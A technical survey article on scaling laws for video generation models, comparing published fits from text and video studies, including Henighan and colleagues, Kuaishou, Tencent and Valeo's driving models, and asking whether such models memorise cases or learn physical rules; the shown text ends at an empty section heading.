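# Scaling laws for video generation models, and whether these models memorise cases or learn rules

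## What a scaling law is, and why video might not follow one

A video generation model is a neural network that produces moving images, usually from a written description, a still picture or the opening frames of a clip. Developers train these models on large collections of video, and the output has improved quickly as the networks, the collections and the computing power have grown. For language models, researchers have measured this kind of improvement and written formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how far a model's error will fall as these resources increase. One question is whether video models follow similar formulas. A harder one is what a video model has learned when its error falls. It may have stored many clips and learned to imitate the most similar one, or it may have learned the regularities behind the clips, such as gravity and momentum.

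Both questions became pressing in February 2024, when OpenAI introduced Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. The accompanying technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), called scaling such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". In Sora's videos, scenes kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved, people often persisted after passing behind something, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. Nobody had built in this behaviour, and OpenAI attributed it to scale alone. But its evidence about scale consisted of sample clips, made from the same inputs at successive levels of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). OpenAI published no model sizes and no error curve to quantify the trend. It also conceded that Sora got shattering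 glass wrong and did not always show food changing when someone ate it.

OpenAI's plans have since changed. In March 2026 it announced that it would shut down the Sora app. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) described the cost of computing as one reason and relayed a report that the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics. By November that plan had changed too. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had begun the year expecting to build robotics on models like Sora, but then found that they could apply general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra to robots directly. These decisions were about money and the quickest way to a working robot, and they did little to settle the scientific claim. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as open whether a system can learn the true dynamics of an environment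 by watching video, or whether it must also act in that environment or start from explicit physics.

### How a video model learns

A single video frame at 1920 by 1080 pixels, one of Sora's formats, holds more than six million colour values, so most systems compress video before modelling it. Engineers first train an encoder (also called a tokeniser) and a decoder together to reconstruct video frames. The encoder compresses the frames into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into pixels. The engineers then usually freeze the encoder and train the main model only on the compressed version. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives this order of training for Genie, Google DeepMind's family of interactive video models. Sora also uses a compression network, which shrinks the video in time as well as in space.

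The main model can learn in either of two ways. In the first, the encoder turns each frame into a grid of tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in a fixed codebook. The model then predicts the tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Training reduces the loss, which here is the cross-entropy, measured in nats. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, a model that gives every entry equal probability scores ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats per token, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 scores zero.

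The second way is denoising, and models that use it are called video diffusion models. The network is trained to estimate a clean compressed clip from a copy mixed with random noise of random strength. The loss is typically the average squared difference between the estimate and the original. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Sora does this with small blocks of video that OpenAI calls spacetime patches. In close variants, including flow matching, the network instead estimates the noise or the direction from the noise to the clip.

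The next-token and denoising losses are different quantities, and each has a floor for a different reason. For next-token prediction, the floor is how unpredictable each token is given the tokens before it. For denoising, the floor comes from the noise, because many clean clips fit the same heavily noised input and the best a network can do is output their average. Training with a different mix of noise levels moves this floor even if the videos stay the same. So a token model and a diffusion model may improve along curves of the same shape, but the constants for one can't be used for the other.

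### The power law and its exponent

The shape in question is usually a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L0 + A·x^(−a)

L is the validation loss, which is the loss on clips held out from training. The variable x is whatever the developer increases: the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), the amount of training data, or the training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as x grows without limit. The term A·x^(−a) is the reducible loss. A sets its size in the chosen units, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −a. The slope can differ between ranges of scale, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the law as a local empirical model.

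The smaller the exponent a, the more x has to grow to lower the loss by a given amount. Suppose L0 is 1 and a model's loss is 2, so the reducible part is also 1. Lowering the loss to 1.5 means halving the reducible part, which takes 2^(1/a) times as much x.

| Exponent a | Increase in x that halves the reducible loss | Increase that cuts it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
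| 0.25 | 16 times | 256 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | about 1 trillion times |

The constant, or floor, matters as much. If the true floor in this example were 1.2 rather than the 1.0 first estimated, the model at 1.5 could improve by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Researchers have to estimate the floor by extrapolating from models that have not reached it.

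The baseline scaling laws come from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted pure power laws with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They also found that the compute-optimal model size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget, grew as compute to the power 0.73, so most of a bigger budget should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that size and data should grow equally, each as compute to the power of about 0.5. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. To test their result, they trained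 Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still the reference point, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train some small models far beyond it because small models cost less to run.

Even the Chinchilla constants had to be corrected. Hoffmann and colleagues had modelled loss as a floor plus two power-law terms, one for parameters and one for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published figure, refitted the formula, and traced the differences from the original fit to rounding and an optimiser that had stopped too early. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. The original fit implied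 training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit implies about 20, which is consistent with how Chinchilla itself was trained.

Their corrected exponents also help in comparing text with video. Together, they imply that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.18 along the compute-optimal path, which looks far steeper than Kaplan's 0.050. Much of the gap arises because Kaplan's formula has no floor, meaning no separate term for the part of the loss that never falls, so that part flattens the whole line. At a loss of 2.5, a curve with a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.18 has almost the same local slope as a floorless curve with an exponent of 0.05.

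### The first measurement on video

The first scaling law for video came more than three years before Sora. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained next-token models on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems to test whether the scaling pattern found in text also held for them. The video data consisted of about 700,000 web clips totalling about 100 hours, an average of about half a second each. They shrank every frame to 64 by 64 pixels, and a frozen encoder converted it into 256 tokens from a codebook of 4,096 entries. The model processed 16 frames at a time, or 4,096 tokens.

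The curve was smooth. With compute C in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), the best loss for each budget followed

L(C) = 0.95 + (C / 0.000022)^(−0.14)

in nats per token. A floor of 0.95 nats corresponds to a choice between two or three equally likely codes at each step. At one petaflop-day the formula gives a loss of 1.17, of which 0.22 is reducible. A hundred times more compute brings the total to 1.07, a drop of 9 per cent that removes nearly half of the reducible part; halving it takes about 140 times the compute. Against model size the exponent was 0.24, so about 18 times the parameters would halve the reducible loss. Set beside the 0.18 for text with a floor, 0.14 for video is a little slower, though of the same order. It would be wrong to set it beside Kaplan's 0.050 and conclude that video scales better than text.

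The two fits gave different floors, 1.01 against model size and 0.95 against compute. They should agree if both estimate the same unpredictability in the data, but the difference of 0.06 is more than a quarter of the reducible loss at one petaflop-day. The size-based floor is less reliable because, as Henighan and colleagues warned, their largest models had not finished converging. They still extrapolated a long way, forecasting that it would take a model of around 10^13 parameters and about 10,000 petaflop-days to come within a few nats of the floor on the last frame of a half-second clip at thumbnail resolution. That is about one and a half times the compute used for Gopher.

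Henighan and colleagues found that the optimal model size for video grew as compute to the power 0.71. Across all the domains they studied, the exponent lay between 0.64 and 0.75, and they called a value of about 0.7 nearly universal. Later work has weakened this claim. Their value agreed with Kaplan's 0.73 for text, which Chinchilla then replaced with 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's error on learning-rate schedules, while *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) cites later work that attributes most of it to leaving the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of the count. Henighan and colleagues left them out as well, so the exponents may be similar across domains more because the method was the same than because the data share a property. Using newer methods on video games, Pearce and colleagues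 found that the choice of encoder changes the exponent.

Henighan and colleagues also noticed that their trends could not all continue. On small images, the line for loss against compute would eventually pass below the line for loss against data, which is impossible, since a model cannot beat the best result that its data allow. At least one of the lines has to bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can bend:

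y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here y is the loss or some other score, and a is its limit. The product runs over any number of breaks, each with a location d_i, a sharpness f_i and a change of slope c_i. With no breaks, the formula reduces to the ordinary power law plus a constant. Caballero and colleagues refitted the 2020 video curve and accurately forecast the runs with more compute from those with less. This is mild evidence that video scales regularly. The extra constants make a good fit easier, though, and Caballero and colleagues did not compare the two formulas on the video data. The fit can also miss a break that no run has reached yet. In their own work on four-digit addition, the curve broke at around 415 training examples, and they could forecast the rest only after including runs with at least 720.

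### Why video could behave differently

Half-second clips at thumbnail size are an easy test. There are reasons to doubt that the scaling pattern seen in text models holds for longer, sharper clips, or that it means the same thing if it does.

In most video clips, each frame is nearly a copy of the one before it, and during training a next-token model always has the true earlier frames to copy from. Henighan and colleagues found a much larger loss on the first frame than on later ones, and treated that frame as a separate image-modelling problem. A billion video tokens may therefore contain far less new information than a billion text tokens. If so, the token count overstates the amount of data, and a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter has no obvious equivalent for video.

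Video also differs from text because the quantities that matter in a moving scene, such as speed, are continuous, while a new sentence is mostly a new arrangement of familiar words. A ball can roll at 3.17 metres per second when no training clip contains that speed, or it can roll faster than any ball in the clips. However large the training set, some values will fall between its examples and others outside their range.

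The frozen encoder also limits what the model can learn. In the 2020 set-up, each token stood for a patch of roughly 4 by 4 pixels, and the 256 tokens took up about a thirty-second of the storage of the original frame. A slight change in a ball's speed may not alter any token. If the encoder discards the difference, the main model cannot recover it from that frame, and the loss does not penalise the omission because it compares only tokens. A model could therefore reach its loss floor and still lack the information it needs to get the motion right.

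Probably the most serious reason is that appearance dominates the loss. If a ball covers four of the 256 tokens in a frame and the model sends it the wrong way, the loss might rise by two nats on each of eight tokens, the four where the ball is and the four where the model predicted it. The average for the frame then rises by 16/256, or about 0.06 nats. If one clip in a hundred shows a moving ball, the validation loss rises by only about 0.0006 nats, too little to notice beside the gains from rendering grass and skin better. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a falling loss may reflect a kind of curriculum, in which the model learns shapes and colours first, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and finally the behaviour of other agents. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

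A falling loss curve is poor evidence that a model is learning physics, but a flat one is also poor evidence that learning has stopped. If physics accounts for only the last small fraction of the loss, the most valuable learning may happen where the curve already looks flat. Henighan and colleagues found something similar with still images. When they retrained image-generation models to classify pictures, the classification error kept falling with model size long after the generative loss had come close to its floor.

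### Imitating cases and following rules

Several kinds of test help show what a model has learned. If a model has trained on clips of balls rolling across a floor at between 1 and 4 metres per second, a new clip of a ball at 2.7 metres per second is an in-distribution test, because it falls within the range of the training data. A ball at 6 metres per second is an out-of-distribution test, and it tests extrapolation because the speed is beyond the training range rather than in a gap within it. If all the red balls in training were slow and all the fast balls were blue, a fast red ball tests combinatorial generalisation, which is correct behaviour on a new combination of elements that each appeared in training.

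A model might handle any of these by case-based generalisation, which means imitating the most similar training examples, or by applying a rule it has learned. Given a few opening frames of the ball moving at 6 metres per second, a case-based model might continue the clip with the ball slowing to 4, the nearest speed in its training data. A model that has learned the rule would keep the ball moving at 6 metres per second, as it would for any other speed. Inside the training range, the two can be impossible to tell apart.

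A low validation loss does not show whether a video model has memorised cases or learned rules. Held-out clips come from the same distribution as the training clips, so nearly every one has a close neighbour in the training set, and a model that copies neighbours does well. A smooth scaling curve for video does not show which it has done either, because pure recall can produce one. If a program only looks up the nearest stored example, and its n examples are spread evenly over one quantity, such as speed, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks as 1/n. With d independent quantities, it shrinks as n^(−1/d), which is a power law whose exponent gets smaller as the scenes get more complicated.

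Early evidence on extrapolation comes from Henighan's mathematics problems, with models trained on difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested on levels up to 19. Bigger models did better on the harder problems, but models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar for text, where switching to a different kind of writing raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, but the loss still fell in step with the training loss. This evidence suggests that scale helps outside the training range by improving performance inside it. It is less clear that this applies to a ball moving faster than any in the training videos, because different collections of English prose overlap heavily, while a speed of 6 metres per second lies outside a range that stops at 4.

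A more direct test is to remove the training examples closest to a test question. Accuracy should then fall if the model depends on similar cases, but not if it has learned the rule. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), a study of arithmetic in language models, defines the two kinds of reasoning by this test. On five basic tasks, including addition and linear regression, the results pointed to dependence on cases. The same test suits video well if the experimenter controls exactly which speeds, sizes and shapes the training clips contain. Web video rarely allows that control, but a simulator does. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) cites the simulated-ball experiments of Kang and colleagues as evidence that video models also generalise by case.

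## Kuaishou's scaling law for video diffusion transformers

Henighan and colleagues fitted their 2020 curve to next-token models of thumbnail-sized video clips half a second long. Most video generators today are instead diffusion transformers, which are diffusion models built on the transformer, the network design behind language models. The first detailed scaling law for these came in November 2024 from two Chinese universities and Kuaishou, the company that makes the Kling video generator. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wanted to work out, before the full training run, how large a model to build for a given compute budget and which training settings to use.

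Their experiments were small. Each clip had 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, which an encoder compressed into 1,280 tokens. (A token in a diffusion model is a small block of compressed video, not an entry from a codebook.) The four models in the fit had 0.017, 0.057, 0.13 and 0.26 billion parameters. They trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens, or up to about nine million clips, from Panda-70M, a collection of captioned clips. Yin and colleagues measured success only by validation loss on 2,000 clips, because they saw no consistent way to align the existing video benchmarks.

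### Why the training settings matter

Batch size and learning rate both affected the fit. The batch size is the number of clips (or tokens) that the model processes before each update of its parameters, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves them. Many scaling studies use the same values for every model. Yin and colleagues argue that video diffusion models are more sensitive to these choices than language models are, though they trained no language models for comparison.

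Their reasoning starts from the expected change in loss after one update:

ΔL ≈ −η‖G‖² + ½η²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here η is the learning rate, B the batch size, G the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), H the curvature of the loss, and Σ the spread of the gradients from individual clips. The first term is the reduction in loss from stepping against the gradient. The second is the increase from overshooting, part of which comes from noise that shrinks as the batch grows. But if the total number of training tokens T is fixed, a bigger batch leaves fewer updates (T/B). So an intermediate batch size is best, and it changes as the model and the data grow. The best learning rate also changes, because large steps reduce the loss more early in training but overshoot later.

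The argument shows that a best setting exists without giving its value. To find it, Yin and colleagues tried many combinations, kept those with a loss within 0.02 per cent of the minimum, and fitted

B = 21,797 · T^0.8080 · N^0.1906

η = 0.0002 · T^(−0.0453) · N^(−0.1619)

with B in tokens, and both T and the number of parameters N in billions. Ten times more data calls for a batch 6.4 times larger, only 1.6 times as many updates, and a learning rate about 10 per cent lower. A model ten times larger calls for a batch 1.6 times larger and a learning rate nearly a third lower. Yin and colleagues then searched a grid of settings for a model of 1.07 billion parameters, four times larger than any in the fit, and found the lowest loss at the settings they had predicted.

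For comparison, the Kuaishou team repeated the study with a fixed batch of 128 clips and a fixed learning rate of 0.00025. By their rule, the best batch in these experiments ranged from about 14 clips, for the smallest model on the least data, to about 98, for the largest model on the most. A batch of 128 was therefore too big in every run, and by the widest margin in the shortest ones. At any given compute budget, bigger models have shorter runs, so the fixed batch probably handicapped big models at small budgets and did less harm as budgets grew. That would make the best model size appear to rise too steeply with compute. The exponent was indeed higher with the fixed settings, at 0.52, than with the tuned ones, at 0.41.

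*Chimera*, a later paper from Adobe (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general point. It compared one family of image models, trained with learning rates adjusted to each model's size, with a matching family trained at a single rate tuned on a small model. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.48 to 0.51 in the first family and 0.58 to 0.59 in the second. Extrapolating the second law to a thousand times more compute would give a model about twice as large as it should be.

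There is less agreement on how best to adjust the settings. In *Summer-22B*, a report on a video model from the company fal, Ryu and Han (2026) used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for scaling learning rates with the width of the network. This let them carry settings from models of 30 million parameters to models of 1 billion with little adjustment. But the best learning rate still rose with the square root of the batch size and fell with the square root of the number of updates. They suggest splitting extra training evenly between larger batches and more updates, whereas Yin and colleagues' rule puts most of it into larger batches.

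### Splitting a budget between size and data

With the settings tuned, Yin and colleagues took five compute budgets between 3 × 10^17 and 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. For each, they trained models of several sizes, drew a parabola through the losses and read off the size at its lowest point. The five lowest points gave

N_opt = 1.5787 · C^0.4146

where C is in FLOPs and N_opt is in parameters, no longer in billions. At 10^18 FLOPs the best size is about 46 million parameters, and at 10^19 it is about 119 million, or 2.6 times larger. The rest of the tenfold increase pays for about 3.9 times as many tokens. Under Chinchilla's equal split for text, size and data would each grow 3.2 times. The gap widens with scale. A thousandfold increase in compute means a model about 18 times larger on 57 times the data by the Kuaishou formula, against 32 times for each by Chinchilla's.

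A second formula gives the loss for any combination of size and data, including sizes that are not optimal:

L(T, N) = (T_c/T)^0.2917 + (N_c/N)^0.3188 + 0.4856

T_c is 0.0373, N_c is 0.0082, and the irreducible loss is 0.4856. As printed, the formula does not reproduce the paper's own numbers. Yin and colleagues fitted the same form to single images and predicted a loss of 0.6414 for one test run, but the printed formula gives 0.97 with their image constants. The intended formula probably applies the exponents only to T and N, so that the first term is T_c/T^0.2917, and measures both quantities in billions. This gives a loss of 0.640 for the same run.

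If compute is proportional to N × T, the two exponents in the loss formula imply, whatever the units, that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.2917/(0.2917 + 0.3188), or 0.48. That is close to Chinchilla's equal split. Yin and colleagues instead got 0.4294 from the loss formula by fitting a quadratic across the discrete model sizes that whole numbers of layers allow. They reported a 3.57 per cent mismatch in slope between this and the 0.4146 from the parabolas. With the fixed settings, the same two methods gave 0.3643 and 0.5224, a mismatch of 30.26 per cent.

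The disagreement is easier to see in model sizes. At 10^22 FLOPs, the four fitted lines give these optimal sizes:

| Training settings | From the lowest points of the parabolas | From the loss formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for each run | 2.1 billion parameters | 2.4 billion |
| Fixed | 4.0 billion | 1.0 billion |

The paper's best-known result is a 39.9 per cent saving in parameters at similar loss. It compares a model size of 2.4 billion parameters, predicted by the loss formula with tuned settings, with one of 4.0 billion, predicted by the parabola method without them, so both the method and the settings differ. When only the settings differ, the parabola method gives a saving of 48 per cent, but the loss formula gives a model more than twice as large with tuned settings. If the formula's exponent is really 0.48, the 2.4 billion figure rises to between 3.5 and 4 billion, and most of the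 saving disappears. No run tested any of these sizes at 10^22 FLOPs, a budget about 1,700 times larger than any in the fit. The better-supported finding is that the two methods roughly agree when the settings suit each run and differ fourfold when they don't.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Yin and colleagues tested the loss formula well outside the fitted range. They trained a 1.07-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, and its loss differed from the prediction by 0.03 per cent. They also trained a 0.72-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, and the difference was 0.15 per cent. This second run took 5.85 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly a hundred times the largest compute budget used to fit the size formula.

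These percentages make the fit look better than it is, because they measure the error against the total loss, most of which is irreducible. In the image test, the predicted loss was 0.6414 and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.17 per cent, which Yin and colleagues count as accurate. But the irreducible loss in that fit was 0.6183, so the formula predicted a reducible loss of 0.023 when the actual figure was 0.016, an overestimate of almost half.

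The video forecasts hold up better. If the loss formula has its probable form, the reducible loss, which is the part that scale can change, is about 0.027 in the first test and 0.018 in the second. The errors are roughly 0.6 and 4 per cent of it. That is still a good result for an extrapolation of this length, and it is evidence that the loss of video diffusion models falls predictably.

It is much weaker evidence about the best model size. At the budget of the second test, the formula gives almost the same loss for 0.64 billion parameters as for 1.28 billion. Dropping to 0.32 billion raises the loss by about 0.16 per cent, which is about the same as the forecast error. Yin and colleagues trained only one model at that budget, and a single result close to the predicted loss can't show which of these sizes is best.

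They treat the flatness as an advantage, since a developer can choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run and give up little. That is true of the loss, but 0.16 per cent of the total loss is between 4 and 5 per cent of the reducible loss, and mistakes in the motion of a small object may account for even less than that. Their experiments could not detect whether the smaller model handles motion as well.

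Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only validation loss, varied neither resolution nor frame rate, and kept the learning rate constant during each run. They add that the field lacks a standard measure of video quality, and warn that results from small models at low resolution may not carry over to large models at high resolution. *Abra* (2026), a scaling study of image generation, singles out the small size of the models in the fit. Later work covers much larger models, such as the driving models of up to 9 billion parameters in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026).

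### How developers choose a model's size

Makers of large video generators have used such laws, but loosely. To study scaling for the 30-billion-parameter video model described in *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta trained versions with 5, 9, 17 and 30 billion parameters on compute budgets from 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs. The best sizes were close to those predicted by the law Meta had fitted for text in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Meta suggested that the text law might also work for media models. The evidence is thin, because the runs covered only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from still images, and the budgets spanned less than a factor of two, which is too narrow a range to establish an exponent. Even Meta's smallest candidate was twice the size that Yin and colleagues' formulas give for 10^22 FLOPs.

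Meta also checked whether validation loss tracks human judgements of video quality by asking raters to compare videos from pairs of checkpoints in a single training run. Raters preferred the later checkpoint, which had the lower loss, on overall quality in all four pairs, by margins of 0.4 to 16 percentage points. But they rated it slightly worse on consistency between frames in three of the four. The differences in consistency are small and could be noise, but they give little reason to assume that a lower loss brings steadier objects.

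For *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent fitted a scaling law to video itself. It first trained seven image models of 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, then continued training the best checkpoints on video. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.56 for images and 0.36 for video. Under the video law, Tencent's choice of 13 billion parameters is optimal at about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs and roughly 900 billion tokens. Tencent says it also considered the cost of training and running the model, and that the law covers only the first, low-resolution stage of training. It kept its settings consistent across the image models, which Yin and colleagues warn against. Its image exponent is close to the inflated one that Ge and colleagues produced with a single learning rate.

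ByteDance's *Seaweed-7B* (2025) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters. ByteDance chose that size so the model could run on a single GPU, because generating a video costs far more than generating text and a service pays for every clip. Training took 665,000 GPU-hours. ByteDance reports that the model matched or beat some much larger models, and credits its choice of data, design and training strategy.

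Ge and colleagues did use their scaling law, the most recent of these, to plan the size of a model with 11 billion parameters, only 2 billion of which are active for any one token. They trained 30 video models from scratch on five-second clips, with up to 9.5 × 10^20 FLOPs each, and estimated the exponent in three ways. By all three estimates, model size should grow slightly faster than data as the compute budget increases, whereas Kuaishou and Tencent found the opposite.

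| Source | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Growth in size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (text) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| *HunyuanVideo* (video stage) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 2.3 times |
| Yin and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.57 to 0.59 | 2.6 times |
| Ge and colleagues (video) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 3.5 to 3.7 times |

Part of the spread is statistical. For one of their three estimates, Ge and colleagues give an 80 per cent interval of 0.47 to 0.80, which includes an equal split but not 0.41. Initialisation may explain more. Tencent's video models began as trained image models, and Yin and colleagues also list an image model, PixArt, as their initialisation. A network that has already learned appearance from images may need extra capacity less than it needs more video, while one trained from scratch has to learn appearance and motion together.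 Ge and colleagues also used checkpoints from a single run to represent several data budgets, so they could not give each budget its own batch size, as the Kuaishou rule requires. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a developer planning a thousandfold increase in compute could still justify a model either 12 or 49 times larger, depending on which law they trust.

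## Valeo's driving models: a law tested by a run eight times larger

Kuaishou and Tencent both started their video models from trained image models, so it is hard to tell how much of their scaling laws comes from video. In August 2026 valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the French car-parts maker Valeo, published *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, a study of video diffusion models trained from scratch on driving footage. The researchers carried out more than 200 training runs, with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the results, predicted the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters, and then trained that model.

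Driving footage is expensive to record, and privacy law restricts its use, so developers can't easily collect more. The Valeo team had 5,500 hours from 28 countries, supplied by the company NATIX. They cut the front-camera footage into about 6.3 million training clips of 2.5 seconds each, at nine frames per second and 320 by 416 pixels. A frozen encoder from the Wan 2.1 video generator compressed the ten million colour values in each clip into about 233,000 numbers. The team trained the models with flow matching, giving them the first frame of each clip.

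Because the stock of clips was fixed, long runs had to repeat them. The team therefore measured training exposure, the number of clips a model sees, including repeats, and treated the amount of distinct footage as a separate quantity.

### Three laws and what each holds fixed

The team fitted a power law plus a constant in three ways:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|
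| Model size N, in millions of parameters | Exposure, at 10 million clips | 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125) |
| Exposure D, in tens of millions of clips | Model size (here 1.1 billion parameters) | 0.078 + 0.0050·D^(−0.712) |
| Compute C, in TFLOPs (10^12 operations) | Nothing: the best tested size and exposure for each budget | 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154) |

To fit the size law, Valeo's researchers trained 72 models of 11 sizes with different batch sizes, learning rates and random seeds, and kept the best result at each size. The loss fell from 0.1528 for the smallest model to 0.0828 for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. The fitted curve was within 0.56 per cent of the measurements on average.

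The exposure exponent averages 0.74 across the 11 sizes, against 0.21 for model size. The two exponents describe different gaps, so comparing them doesn't show that data matter far more than size. The team fitted the exposure law to each model separately, so its floor is the loss that model would reach if it trained forever. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model that floor is 0.078, and after 10 million clips its loss is only 0.005 higher. Because the exponent is high, this gap closes quickly, halving with about 2.6 times as many clips. The gap in the size law at the same point is 0.023, more than four times as large.

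Comparing the effect of doubling each quantity is fairer, because doubling either the parameters or the clips roughly doubles the compute. Starting from the 1.1-billion-parameter model at 10 million clips, the fits imply that doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 0.0032, while doubling the number of clips lowers it by 0.0019. Extra training helps more only earlier in a run, when the loss is still far above the level where it would flatten out. Similarly, the 135-million-parameter model would level off at 0.092 however long it trained, but a model about twice its size had already reached 0.0909 after 10 million clips.

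Consistent with this, the Valeo team concluded that longer training is the fastest way to improve a model of a fixed size, but that the best model size still rises with the compute budget. They didn't fit an exponent to that rise, so their runs don't settle the dispute over how quickly model size should grow.

The compute law is the relevant one for a developer who can choose both model size and exposure. At the budget planned for the large model, about 1.4 × 10^9 TFLOPs, it gives a loss of 0.0753, of which 0.0231 is reducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.154), a cut of 30 per cent, and brings the total to 0.0684. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the original compute and brings the total to 0.0638, only 15 per cent lower than at the original budget. Halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,000 times the original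 budget.

This rate is close to other measurements on video. Henighan and colleagues found a compute exponent of 0.14 for next-token models. If a loss formula has exponents a for size and b for data, the reducible loss along the compute-optimal path falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.152 for the formula that Yin and colleagues fitted. *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier driving study from Valeo's laboratory, gives −0.151 for next-token models. The fits are probably less precise than this agreement suggests. Bartoccioni and colleagues estimated five constants from checkpoints of only two model sizes, and in any of these fits a slightly different loss floor would change the exponent. But all four imply that halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 to 140 times the compute.

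### How good the forecast was

The compute law predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million clips. The actual model reached 0.0781, the lowest loss in the study, after 12 million clips. The team reports an error of 3.6 per cent for this model, which was eight times larger than any used to fit the law.

For comparison, a forecast of no improvement over the 1.1-billion-parameter model would have put the loss at 0.0828, an error of 6 per cent. A better test is how much of the predicted improvement the larger model achieved. The size law predicted a loss of 0.0746, a gain of about 0.008 over the smaller model, and the measured gain was about 0.005. Some of that gain came from extra data, because the large model saw 20 per cent more clips than the prediction assumed. Its fitted training curve gives a loss of 0.0786 at 10 million clips, so with equal data the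 gain was 0.0042, about half of the forecast.

The same miss is larger when measured in parameters or compute. The size law predicts that a model of about 3 billion parameters would reach a loss of 0.0786, and the compute law predicts that reaching 0.0781 would take about two-fifths of the compute the team used. An error of a few per cent in the predicted loss can therefore mean a two- or threefold error in the resources needed to reach a given loss.

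The team attributes the gap to the learning rate. Training became unstable at 9 billion parameters, so they cut the rate tenfold after 3.2 million clips, a change the smaller runs had not needed. This is plausible, since Yin and colleagues had found video diffusion models sensitive to the learning rate, though their rule would lower it by less than a third for a model eight times larger. The method of fitting may also have contributed. Each point on the size curve was the best of, on average, six or seven runs, whereas the large model had no comparable search over settings. The curve may also bend. The gap is about four times the typical error of the size fit, but without any model between 1.1 and 9 billion parameters, the data can't separate these explanations. The team says that runs at 3 or 4 billion would make the estimate more precise.

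They also cite the large model's training curve as independent confirmation, because its fitted floor of 0.0748 is within 1 per cent of the predicted 0.0753. This check is weaker than it looks, because the prediction was for 10 million clips and the floor is for unlimited training. By that same curve, the model would need about 160 million clips to reach 0.0753.

Earlier driving models had passed similar tests. *GAIA-1* (2023), from the British self-driving company Wayve, describes a next-token model with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Wayve fitted a curve to models of up to 650 million parameters and found that the curve predicted the large model's final loss with high accuracy, but gave no error figure. Bartoccioni and colleagues fitted models of up to 318 million parameters and predicted the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.06 per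 cent. Their fitted floor was 4.574 nats and the total loss about 5, so scaling could reduce only a small part of the loss used to calculate that percentage. Together with the Valeo result, these tests are good evidence that loss on driving video keeps falling with scale, but weaker evidence about how much a particular larger model will gain.

### Training on the same footage again

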